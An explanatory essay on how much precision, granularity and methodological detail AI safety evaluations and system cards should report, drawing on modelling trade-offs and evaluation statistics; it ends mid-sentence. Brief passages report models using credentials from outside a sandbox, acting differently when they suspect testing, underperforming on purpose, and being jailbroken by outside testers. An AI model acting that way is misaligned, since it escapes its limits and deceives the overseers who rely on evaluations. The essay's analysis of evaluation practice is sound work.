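# How much detail AI safety evaluations and risk reports should carry

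## What AI evaluations and risk reports are, and what "detail" means in them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run evaluations before they release a model, both to show how useful it is and to find out whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, or might act against its users' wishes. Most of the results appear in a system card, which the developer publishes with the model to describe its tests and safeguards (some companies call it a model card or a model report). Some developers also write a risk report, in which they use evaluations, safeguards and other evidence to argue for an overall judgement of how much risk their models pose.

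These documents mix very detailed statements with very coarse ones. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as "low". According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company also ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. A reader could reasonably want more detail than the one-word rating gives but have no use for the difference between 3.1% and 3.3%.

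### From a test to a decision

A hypothetical company has a model ready for release. Its security team writes 200 tasks in which the model must break into a practice server, and gives the model one attempt at each. A program marks an attempt as a success if the model retrieves a file it isn't authorized to read. The model succeeds 62 times, a score of 31%.

The company has a policy that any model able to break into defended networks without human help may go only to vetted customers. This policy sets a threshold, which is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer or regulator is supposed to act. Because the policy doesn't specify a test score, the team agreed beforehand to treat 50% as the sign that a model has crossed the threshold. This model scored 31%, so the team writes in the system card that it does not reach the threshold, a vice-president signs off, and the company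 releases it to everyone. If the score had been 60%, she would have restricted the model to vetted customers or delayed it until the engineers had built better safeguards.

Real cards follow the same steps, with many more tests and much more judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It then released the model in two forms. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are programs that detect and block requests in risky areas of biology and cybersecurity. It gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted.

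OpenAI has its own scale, with levels named High and Critical. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and judged that none reached High in AI self-improvement. It released the models broadly with safeguards and limited the most sensitive capabilities to users it had vetted. Google staggered the release of Gemini 4 Carbon, with cyber defenders first and wider access later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

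### Who reads the result

The developer's own managers have the most options, since they can release, restrict or delay a model, or ask for another test. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes what others could do with safety information. A government body that receives a safety report could consult its own specialists in national security or public health, ask the developer for more information, run further evaluations, or recommend new regulatory standards. A rival developer could check its own models for the same danger and tighten its safeguards. Independent experts would advise both. Because these uses differ, the paper proposes giving the three groups different information. All three would see findings on risks and on the measures against them, but only governments would see details of current and upcoming training runs.

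Outside reviewers can repeat a developer's tests, or attack its safeguards, and report what they find. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, did this for GPT-5.6. In every round, often within hours, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, meaning attacks that get past the safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific attacks, and noted in its card that the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. The institute could prompt repairs and put a warning on record, but OpenAI still decided whether to launch. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both expanding this kind of work amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence.

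Customers decide whether to use a model, which version to use, and what to use it for. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos, while everyone can use Fable. Members of the public can decline to use a model and press their representatives for rules, but they have no say in a particular release.

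A finding is actionable when it can change or justify a choice the reader has the power to make. The invented 31% is actionable for the vice-president because she knows the threshold, but real readers often don't. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cites an exercise in which expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on biological problems. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed CB-2, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have crossed it, which a more precise estimate would not have shown either.

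### Different things called detail

Someone who asks for "more detail" in a system card may want more digits, a narrower range, more breakdowns, a fuller account of the method or more evidence. A developer can supply any one of these without the others.

Extra digits are the easiest kind of detail to add. OpenAI scores its models from 0 to 1 on how reliably they avoid producing disallowed content, and reports the scores to three decimal places. On gore, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.708, Terra 0.600 and Luna 0.585. These are the results on one set of test prompts, and the digits don't show how much the scores would change if OpenAI ran the test again with other prompts.

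Precision here means how narrow a range someone states for an estimate, whether or not the estimate is close to the truth. OpenAI forecast before launch that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. It took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and counted violations with an automatic labeller. It then tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5 in the same way and comparing the results with that model's real record. The median error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors mostly among the rarer kinds of violation. An error of 1.2 in either direction would put the harassment rate anywhere between about 7 and about 10 per 100,000 turns, so the decimal place in 8.6 adds very little information.

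Accuracy is how close an estimate is to the truth, which is separate from how precise it is. Suppose the invented company reports a score of 31.0%, but its team stopped every run after an hour. An outside tester gives the model a full day per task, and it solves 116 of the 200 tasks, or 58%. The company's figure was precise but wrong as an estimate of what the model can do. A colleague's guess of "somewhere between a third and two-thirds" would have been correct, but it would still have left the vice-president unable to decide, because that range lies on both sides of the 50% line.

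The one-hour limit misled the company, and a reader could have caught the problem only from a description of the method. One sentence about method can matter more than a page of scores. The *GPT-5.6 August update* explains that OpenAI ran safety evaluations at the models' lowest reasoning settings, which most people use, and capability evaluations at the highest, to find the upper bound. A reader who missed that sentence might think both sets of scores described the same model under the same conditions.

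Granularity is how finely an author breaks results down, for example by task, hazard, user group or single test item. OpenAI's table of disallowed content gives 56 scores, one for each of seven models in each of eight categories. For other tests, the company plots a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of giving one number. Finer breakdowns show where a model is weak, but they don't make any single figure more certain, and each figure rests on a smaller share of the data.

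Detail can also mean the amount of supporting evidence, and more evidence can make the picture less tidy. OpenAI's own high-level biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed a slight decline from the previous model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, notes that one outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, and another, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's tests would have had a more precise but less justified view than someone who had seen all three.

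Decisions also depend on generalisability, which is how far a finding holds for models, tasks, users and settings other than those tested. A model's score at breaking into practice servers does not show whether a bank's network would be easier or harder to break into. A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security.

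### How long the documents are

Page counts are easy to get, and people use them to compare developers. A social-media thread of July 2026 listed 319 pages for Claude Fable 5, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Google's Gemini 3. The first two figures are close to the page counts of the developers' files. Anthropic's card, as revised on 25 June, ends on page 317. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also gave 319, so an earlier copy may have been slightly longer. OpenAI's card of 9 July ends on page 80. OpenAI had earlier published a preview version and promised to update it, which may explain the 77. The Gemini 3 figure comes only from the thread.

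The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared seven developers for 2025 and separately counted the pages on "frontier risk", meaning severe dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. The table shows its counts beside the 2026 cards, for which the last column gives the length of the closest matching chapters.

| Document | Year | Pages | Pages on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
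| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 2026 | 317 | about 54 |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 2026 | 80 | about 48 |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 2025 | 122 | 36 |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 2025 | 31.5 | 16 |
| DeepSeek R1, technical report | 2025 | 22 | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2025 | 17 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 2025 | 14.5 | 1 |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu AI), technical report | 2024 | 12.5 | none |
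| Grok 3 (xAI) | 2025 | no card found | none |

Anthropic's card was about four times as long as OpenAI's in both years. In 2026, most of the extra length was outside the chapters on severe risks. Anthropic's card has 119 pages on the model's behaviour and honesty, 56 on its general capabilities and 34 on its possible welfare, and the last two pages list web addresses that Anthropic blocked during one benchmark. OpenAI's card has more on cyber capability tests, with about 11 pages compared with about 7 in Anthropic's. The comparison by chapter is rough because Anthropic's behaviour chapter includes some subjects that OpenAI puts under severe risks, such as whether a model underperforms on purpose.

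Length partly reflects how much a report covers. thezvi writes in *GPT-5.6* that the GPT-5.6 card was a light read because it lacked much of what an Anthropic card contains. But length is a poor measure of precision or usefulness. The Future of Life Institute also rated how detailed each section was, and it gave Google's three pages on cybersecurity a "high" and OpenAI's eight a "moderate". Google had published its test suite and methods elsewhere, so its card could be brief. Anthropic made the case for Claude 4's safeguards in a separate 25-page report, which is not included in the 122 pages.

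The page count also depends on format. The institute measured Meta's card by printing a web page, and OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) as a set of web pages with a PDF. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 cards from nine developers, lists word counts, including 28,000 for GPT-6 Astra.

A long report can still misstate its main conclusion. When Anthropic published the Fable 5 card on 9 June 2026, the summary listed the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as "low", but the full chapter concluded that it was "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary sixteen days later. By September, the company had adopted "low" as its actual rating, in cards including its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic explained in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it had become less certain after incidents during cybersecurity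 evaluations.

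## Why accuracy, interpretability and generalisability compete in risk prediction

A risk model turns facts about a case into an estimate of how likely some harm is. It can be a points table that a nurse fills in by hand, a regression equation, or a neural network with millions of parameters. Its builders want it to be accurate, to generalise beyond their own data, and to be interpretable, meaning that users can see how it reached its estimates. They often find that improving one of these makes another worse. Scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether modellers can avoid such trade-offs. The argument began in ecology, where researchers had to model systems with far more parts than anyone could measure.

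### Levins's three strategies

By the mid-1960s, population genetics and population ecology were merging. Geneticists had ignored how crowded a population was and how old its members were, and ecologists had ignored evolution. One way to combine the fields was to put everything into a single model. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) estimated that this would take perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of measured parameters. He expected it to fail because some of the parameters would each take a lifetime to measure, computers of the time could not solve the equations, and any solution would be a complicated expression of sums and products of parameters that "would have no meaning for us". Faster computers have since made such equations easier to solve, but they haven't helped with measuring the parameters or interpreting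 the answer.

So biologists had to simplify, and Levins claimed that no simplified model could maximise generality, realism and precision together. Generality is the range of systems that a model covers. Realism is how closely the model's assumptions match the processes at work, and precision is how exactly it specifies its quantities and predictions. He saw his colleagues giving up one of the three to get the other two.

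Fishery biologists gave up generality. They kept only the parameters that mattered for the short-term behaviour of their own fish, measured those fairly accurately, and solved the equations by computer. Their predictions were precise and testable, but held only for the situation they had modelled.

Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. They liked the Volterra equations, which describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall together. The equations leave out time lags, the physical condition of the animals, and the effect of a species' density on its own growth, but they give exact results for any predator and any prey. The physicists hoped that the errors would mostly cancel, and that small departures from reality would cause only small errors in the conclusions.

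Levins himself and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They drew graphs in which a curve rises or falls, without an equation for its shape, and their conclusions gave the direction of a change but not its size. One was that species in an uncertain environment evolve broader niches, meaning they come to use a wider range of resources or conditions.

AI developers make similar choices. OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. Like the fishery models, this forecast gives a number that the company can check, but it covers only one model, one policy and one stream of conversations. Anthropic's rating of "low" for a model's misalignment risk covers many more situations but gives no number.

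A coarse model's conclusion may come from one of its simplifications and not from anything in nature. Levins's remedy was to study the same problem with several models that share a core assumption but simplify differently, and to trust the conclusions they have in common. He checked the claim about niches with three models, and all of them supported it. One compared fitness in two separate environments, another let the environment vary continuously, and the last added the genetics of a single gene with two variants.

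He also gave an example of a conclusion that fails the test. The logistic equation for population growth is

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r is its natural growth rate, and K is the number that the environment can support. Biologists had derived from it that species with a high growth rate have smaller populations on average. Levins pointed out that a single extra term, −px, for losses to predators can reverse this. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which gets larger as r gets larger. Anyone who builds a risk estimate can run the same check by changing an assumption that nobody is sure of and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

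Even a conclusion that passes this test loses information. In the niche models, a habitat can be uncertain because its weather changes, because it is patchy, or because it has little food. A biologist who knows only that the habitat is "uncertain" can't tell which. A one-word risk rating has the same defect. A developer might rate a model's risk "low" because the model can't do much harm or because its safeguards are good, and the two cases call for different precautions.

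### Whether the conflict is necessary

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that Levins had not shown that generality, realism and precision must conflict. They defined a model as more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it accounts for more of the independent variables known to have an effect. They called a model precise if it gives point predictions, meaning single numbers.

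They then looked for a pair of models in which one beats the other on realism without losing generality. According to Plutynski, a philosopher of biology, their example used two equations for population growth. The simpler is

dN/dt = rN

in which a population of size N grows at a constant rate r however crowded it gets. The other is

dN/dt = rN + αN²

in which crowding slows growth when α is negative. Setting α to zero turns the longer equation into the shorter one. The longer equation therefore covers every population that the shorter one covers, and it takes account of one more factor. If Orzack and Sober's definitions are right, a modeller can add realism and lose no generality.

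Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that he had never denied this. He had claimed that nobody can maximise all three qualities at once, which he thought so obvious that he offered no argument for it in 1966. He asked readers to picture every available model as a point on a graph, with generality on one axis and realism on the other. A bad model sits near the origin, and almost any change to it improves both. As the model gets better, fewer changes improve both. At the outer boundary, a modeller can improve one only by giving up some of the other. Examples in which everything improves together show only that the starting model was not yet at the boundary. There would be no conflict only if a single model were best on every axis, and Levins put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed that this was true in population biology.

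He also disputed the growth equations. To a mathematician, zero is just another value of α, but a biologist who adds a factor has to look for it, measure it, and perhaps control for it in an experiment. Even a very small negative α changes the equation's behaviour, because the population now has a ceiling. Adding factors can also make a model less realistic. A model in which plants need "nutrients" is true but general. Replacing "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium makes it more specific, but wrongly implies that nitrogen and phosphorus don't matter.

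Adding variables can also reduce precision. Modellers usually start with what they know best, so later additions tend to be things they measure badly. Levins gave the example of epidemic models that have to include how medical bureaucracies respond. Complicated models can also be very sensitive to small errors in their inputs. Levins observed that the very large models of epidemics and the world economy had not made conspicuously more precise predictions than simpler ones.

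*Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (Odenbaugh, 2003) defends Levins by separating two questions. Orzack and Sober asked whether the properties of models conflict logically, while Levins asked what people can do when the system is complex and their abilities are limited, and answering one question doesn't settle the other. *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (Weisberg, 2006) reads Levins as mainly trying to justify the use of several idealised models, which only makes sense if no single model can do everything.

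Matthewson and Weisberg defined the terms more precisely in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building* (2009). In a strict trade-off, raising one quality always lowers the other. In an increase trade-off, the two qualities cannot rise together, although one may rise while the other stays the same. In a Levins trade-off, nobody can maximise both. In simple attenuation, a weaker relation, raising one quality only makes the other harder to achieve.

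Making a model more precise can strictly reduce its generality. Suppose a model assumes that between 2% and 10% of a hospital's patients catch an infection there, and we narrow the range to between 4% and 5%. The narrower model can't fit any hospital that the wider one didn't, and it rules out many possible hospitals. It might still fit every real hospital, if they all fall in the narrower range. How much generality we lose in practice therefore depends on how much the real cases differ.

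Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, describes a tradeoff between how well scientists can test a model against the measurements they have and how widely the model applies. Most measurements come from particular systems at a small scale. Ecologists, for example, want to understand changes over decades and across large regions, but their experiments typically cover a few square metres, and ten years counts as a long study. Scientists often can't directly measure the quantities that apply everywhere, such as evolutionary fitness, so biologists count eggs or food items instead. Rice doesn't regard this tradeoff as a universal limit, and in some cases scientists can improve both testability and applicability.

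Levins was right that no model is likely to be best at everything, but his claim is weak because it leaves open how much of one quality a modeller must give up to gain another. Orzack and Sober were also right that logic alone doesn't require every gain in realism to reduce generality. The practical version of the trade-off has held up best. Once people with limited data, poor measurements and limited attention have fixed the obvious faults, improving one quality usually means losing some of another. So the trade-off doesn't excuse a bad risk estimate. If an estimate is both vague and narrow, its author could probably improve both its precision and its scope.

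### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians have an exact formula for one part of this problem. Suppose the outcome for a case is y = f + e, where f is the true average outcome for cases of that kind and e is random variation with an average of zero. A statistician draws a sample, fits a model to it and gets a prediction g. A different sample would have given a different g. Let m be the average of g over all the samples she might have drawn. Her error on a new case then has three parts:

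y − g = (f − m) + (m − g) + e

She squares this and averages over all possible samples and outcomes. The cross terms disappear, because m − g averages to zero by definition and e averages to zero whatever the sample was. That leaves

expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise.

Bias is f − m, the amount by which the method is wrong on average, usually because the model is too simple. Variance is the average of (g − m)², which measures how much the prediction depends on which sample she drew. Noise is the variance of e, which no model using the same information can remove.

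A hypothetical company sells access to an AI model and wants to predict which customers will break its rules within a year. It has records of 200 past customers. The true risk is 10% for the half who verified their identity and 30% for the rest. The company doesn't know these figures, so it sorts the customers into categories and uses the share who broke the rules in each category as its prediction for that category.

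With a single category, the company predicts about 20% for everyone, which is 10 points too high for half of them and 10 points too low for the rest. Sorting by verification fixes this. The company could also sort by country and industry, to get 20 or 40 equal categories, but in this example neither makes any difference to the risk. The table shows the expected squared error, with a rule-breaker counted as 1 and anyone else as 0. The noise is 0.150 in every row.

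| Categories | Customers in each | Bias² | Variance | Error on the company's own 200 customers | Error on new customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.159 | 0.161 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.149 | 0.152 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.135 | 0.165 |
| 40 | 5 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.120 | 0.180 |

The model fits the company's own records better with every extra category. On new customers, it predicts best with two categories, and with 40 it does worse than a model that gives every customer the same risk. This is because each of the 20 verified categories contains only five customers. Their true risk is 10%, so there is a 59% chance that none of the five broke the rules, and the company would give about 12 of the 20 categories a risk of zero. If the company chose a model by its fit to past records, it would choose the one with 40 categories, which has the worst predictions for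 new customers in the table.

More data would remove most of this problem. With 20,000 past customers, each of the 40 categories would have 500 people in it, and the error on new customers would fall to about 0.150, almost all of it noise. The model with one category would stay at 0.160, because extra records don't correct bias. The company could also reduce the error with its existing 200 records by using shrinkage, which here means adding one-fifth of the category's own rate to four-fifths of the rate for all verified or all unverified customers. The error with 40 categories would then drop from 0.180 to 0.153.

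The formula always holds, but it doesn't imply that a larger model has more variance. Belkin and colleagues showed in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (2019) that the error of some models rises as they grow, then falls again once they have more than enough parameters to fit their training data perfectly. Large neural networks often have that many parameters. The curve in the table is typical of small datasets and simple categories, which most risk scores use.

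### Simple scores and opaque models

The forty-category model would at least be easy to read, unlike many machine-learning models. Builders of those models often say that a model has to be hard to read to be accurate. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, disputes this. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be re-arrested. COMPAS is complicated, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin found that three rules about a defendant's age and past crimes predicted re-arrest as well as COMPAS did.

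Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, write that philosophers and computer scientists often take the conflict between accuracy and interpretability for granted, although they know of no proof of it. They compare it with a conflict between two statistical measures of fairness, which has been proved mathematically. A similar proof would be hard to write for interpretability because people disagree about what makes a model interpretable. Accuracy has a narrow definition, the average error on data that the model didn't see in training. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its builder has restricted its form so that the model is useful to someone or follows what experts know about the subject.

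Simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones because the outcomes are hard to predict. Whether someone is re-arrested, for example, depends on many things that no court record contains, so the irreducible noise is large. Many different models then come close to the best possible error, and there is a fair chance that at least one of them is simple. Rudin and her colleagues have since developed this argument formally, but only for data that would fit in a table with meaningful columns, such as age, blood pressure or number of convictions.

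*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models* (Christodoulou et al., 2019) provides a broader test, covering 71 medical studies that tried both machine learning and logistic regression. Logistic regression adds up a patient's characteristics, each with its own weight, and converts the total into a probability. The review measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

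In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference between machine learning and logistic regression was zero. In the other 137, machine learning did better, by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of its apparent advantage therefore seems to have come from unfair comparisons, such as those where the two methods used different predictors. The estimate of zero is imprecise. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, the confidence interval for machine learning's average would run from 0.71 to 0.78. The median study also had only 1,250 patients and 19 predictors, and the table above shows what happens to flexible models when data are scarce. The review is good evidence about modest hospital datasets, but it is of little use for judging a model with millions of records.

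Complex models predict better when each input means little on its own. A single pixel of a mammogram can't show whether someone has cancer, and nobody has found a short list of rules for the shape of a protein. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, relies on a large neural network. Grote and Buchholz argue that there is no real dilemma here, since biologists don't yet understand how proteins fold, want the best predictions they can get, and can check them in the laboratory. That is a good reason to choose the opaque model, but the biologists still give up an explanation they would like to have. The argument also depends on being able to check the predictions. Someone who predicts a rare disaster can't run an experiment to test the prediction, so the reasoning behind it matters much more.

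Better design can narrow the gap even for images. Grote and Buchholz describe a neural network that compares parts of a mammogram with typical examples it has learned, highlights the areas it used, and reports how similar they are. It is nearly as accurate as the best opaque systems. A doctor can follow its reasoning step by step, though not the calculations inside each step. Researchers can also train a smaller model to imitate a large one (distillation), but Grote and Buchholz note that nobody has yet tried this on AlphaFold.

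A readable model also may not help its readers. In one experiment, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people found a simple model's predictions easier to follow but made no better decisions with it, and failed to correct its mistakes. In another, by Kaur and colleagues, people using interpretable models trusted predictions that were obviously wrong. Most participants in such studies are students or paid online volunteers who have never used the model before and have little reason to care about the answer, so the results may not apply to a doctor or a safety team. But they do show that a developer should check that the intended readers can use an interpretable model before giving up much accuracy for it.

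### A sepsis score in a new hospital

All the comparisons so far assume that the new cases come from the same population as the old ones. Hospitals regularly break this assumption when they buy a risk score built on other hospitals' patients. Researchers can test such a score by external validation, running it on patients from a place whose data was not used to build it.

Hundreds of hospitals used a model sold by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic built the model on about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

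At the alert threshold the hospital used, Epic's sepsis model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis (67%). Yet it raised an alert for 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The study covered one medical centre. Its researchers also defined sepsis differently from Epic, which explains some of the drop in performance, but hospitals still need warnings about sepsis as their doctors diagnose it.

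The model was a form of logistic regression, the same simple method that did so well in the 2019 review, and 405,000 encounters are enough to make the variance small, so neither complexity nor a shortage of data explains the failure well. But interpretability also depends on access, and outside doctors couldn't easily examine the model because Epic treated it as proprietary. The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic was overhauling the model by adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relying less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so an alert that follows the order can come too late to help. The orders were convenient to use because they were already in the records, which is an example of the pull towards available measurements that Rice describes. Epic also began recommending that hospitals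 train the model on their own patients before using it, which in Levins's terms gave up generality for realism and precision.

### Which conflicts more data or better design can remove

The conflict between accuracy and generalisability is hardest to resolve when places differ in ways the model has no information about. If patients with the same recorded symptoms have a 10% risk in one hospital and a 30% risk in another, a single model with no information about the hospital can at best predict an average, which will be wrong in both. More records don't remove this error, which also appears in the one-category row of the table. The builder has to find out what differs between the hospitals and add it to the model, or fit a separate version for each. If the places are alike and the model has only fitted chance patterns in a small sample, more data or shrinkage will fix the problem.

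Accuracy and interpretability conflict much less than people often assume. For tables of meaningful facts, a builder should assume that a simple model can match a complex one until a fair comparison shows otherwise. For images, text and protein structures, the two currently conflict because people have not yet learned to build interpretable models that are as accurate as complex ones. No theorem makes this conflict unavoidable, and hybrid designs have already reduced it.

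Interpretability and generalisability mostly help each other. A model with few parameters has less opportunity to fit the quirks of one sample, and people who can see its inputs can ask whether each will mean the same thing elsewhere. A doctor who had seen antibiotic orders among the inputs to the sepsis score could have raised the problem before any patient was scored. The two goals conflict when a model must become more complicated to cover more places, such as when one score needs separate terms for children's hospitals, cancer wards and rural clinics. Three short scores, each labelled with the patients it is for, may then be easier to use than one long score for everybody.

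## How finely a result can be divided before it is mostly noise

An evaluation score is an average over a sample of test items, so finer breakdowns make it less reliable, as they did with the company's customer predictions. For pass-or-fail tests, readers can estimate the score's uncertainty from the score and the number of items.

### The error in a pass rate

Suppose a model has a probability p of passing an item picked at random from a large pool of similar items. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average mark is p and the variance of a single mark is p(1 − p). Variances of independent items add, so the total over n items has a variance of np(1 − p). The pass rate is that total divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this:

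SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

On a reasonably large test, the measured rate is within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. A model that scores 80% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.3 points, so its margin is about ±2.5 points. If the developer splits the test into 20 categories of 50 items, the margin on each category is about ±11 points. A category score of 80% could then come from a true rate of 69% or 91%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so a margin of ±2.5 points in every category would take 1,000 items in each, or 20,000 in all.

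*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers print the number of questions and the standard error beside every score. For the invented company's 31% on 200 hacking tasks, the margin is ±6.4 points, so sampling error alone would not bring the score near the 50% line. The 0.2-point gap between Claude Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in the sandbox test looks much weaker, because with 1,800 independent scenarios for each model, the margin on the difference is about ±1.2 points, nearly six times the gap.

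Developers can shrink that margin by giving both models the same items and taking the difference in their scores on each one, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance of the difference by a third. Developers can also run each item several times, which averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the randomness in the choice of items. Miller calculates that when difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, four answers per item halve the variance, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

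### Twenty categories and one false alarm

Splitting a score into categories also creates more chances for noise to look like a finding. If a model's true pass rate is exactly 80% in each of 20 categories, and each category has 50 items, its worst category will typically score about 69% and its best about 90%. An analyst who tests each category against 80% at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm.

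The standard correction, named after the mathematician Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below about 5%, but it widens each category's margin from ±11 points to ±17. If the true rate in one category were 95%, the uncorrected test would detect this about nine times in ten and the corrected test about three times in ten. A safety team usually has more to lose from a missed capability than from a false alarm, so it may do better to leave the tests uncorrected and run new items in any category that raises an alarm.

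Partial pooling, a form of the shrinkage that improved the company's customer predictions, keeps all the categories but moves their scores towards the overall mean:

estimate = w × (category score) + (1 − w) × (overall mean), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here σ² is the sampling variance of the category's score, p(1 − p)/n, and τ² is the variance of the true rates across categories. An analyst can estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the observed scores, which is roughly τ² + σ². With 50 items and a rate near 80%, σ² is 32 in squared percentage points. If the 20 observed scores have a variance of 57, then τ² is about 25 (a standard deviation of 5 points) and w is 0.44. A category that scored 66% gets an estimate of about 74%, with a margin of about ±7 points instead of ±11.

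The same weight shows how finely a developer can usefully divide a test. When w is below one half, sampling noise produces more of the observed spread between categories than real differences do. This happens when a category has fewer than p(1 − p)/τ² items, where p is the overall rate and τ is the true spread between categories. The table assumes an overall rate of 80% and a true spread of 5 points at every level of division, so the threshold is 64 items and a 1,000-item test can support about 15 categories. The same test could support about 60 categories if the true spread were 10 points, but only two if it were 2 points.

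| Categories | Items in each | 95% margin | Chance of at least one false alarm | Share of the spread that is noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 5% | not applicable |
| 5 | 200 | ±5.5 points | 23% | 24% |
| 20 | 50 | ±11 points | 64% | 56% |
| 50 | 20 | ±18 points | 92% | 76% |

Partial pooling introduces some bias, which is largest for the unusual categories that a safety team most wants to find. For example, if a model's true rate on a test of dangerous knowledge is 20% in 19 categories and 60% in the last, with 50 items per category, partial pooling would typically pull the estimate for the last category down to a little under 50%. Reports that give pooled estimates should print the raw scores beside them.

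*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that does this kind of pooling for whole suites of tests. The software fits one statistical model to every level at once, with repeated answers grouped within items, items within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. The paper recommends this approach even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. But readers can't redo the calculation by hand, and the analyst has to choose prior distributions, which state what rates are plausible before the data come in, and check that the fitting procedure worked.

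The output is a range of plausible rates with a probability attached to each. Luettgau and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a danger threshold of 25%. It would be unreasonable to call a rate of 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky, so a developer could instead use this output to report the probability that the true rate is above 25%.

### Perfect scores and rare failures

The standard error formula fails when a model passes every item or none, because the estimate of p(1 − p) is then zero and so is the margin, even if the test had only five questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the formula is also unreliable in less extreme cases. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies treating an average as normally distributed when the sample is large.) They simulated thousands of evaluations with known pass rates and counted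 how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer.

They recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising. For an observed rate r, its ends are

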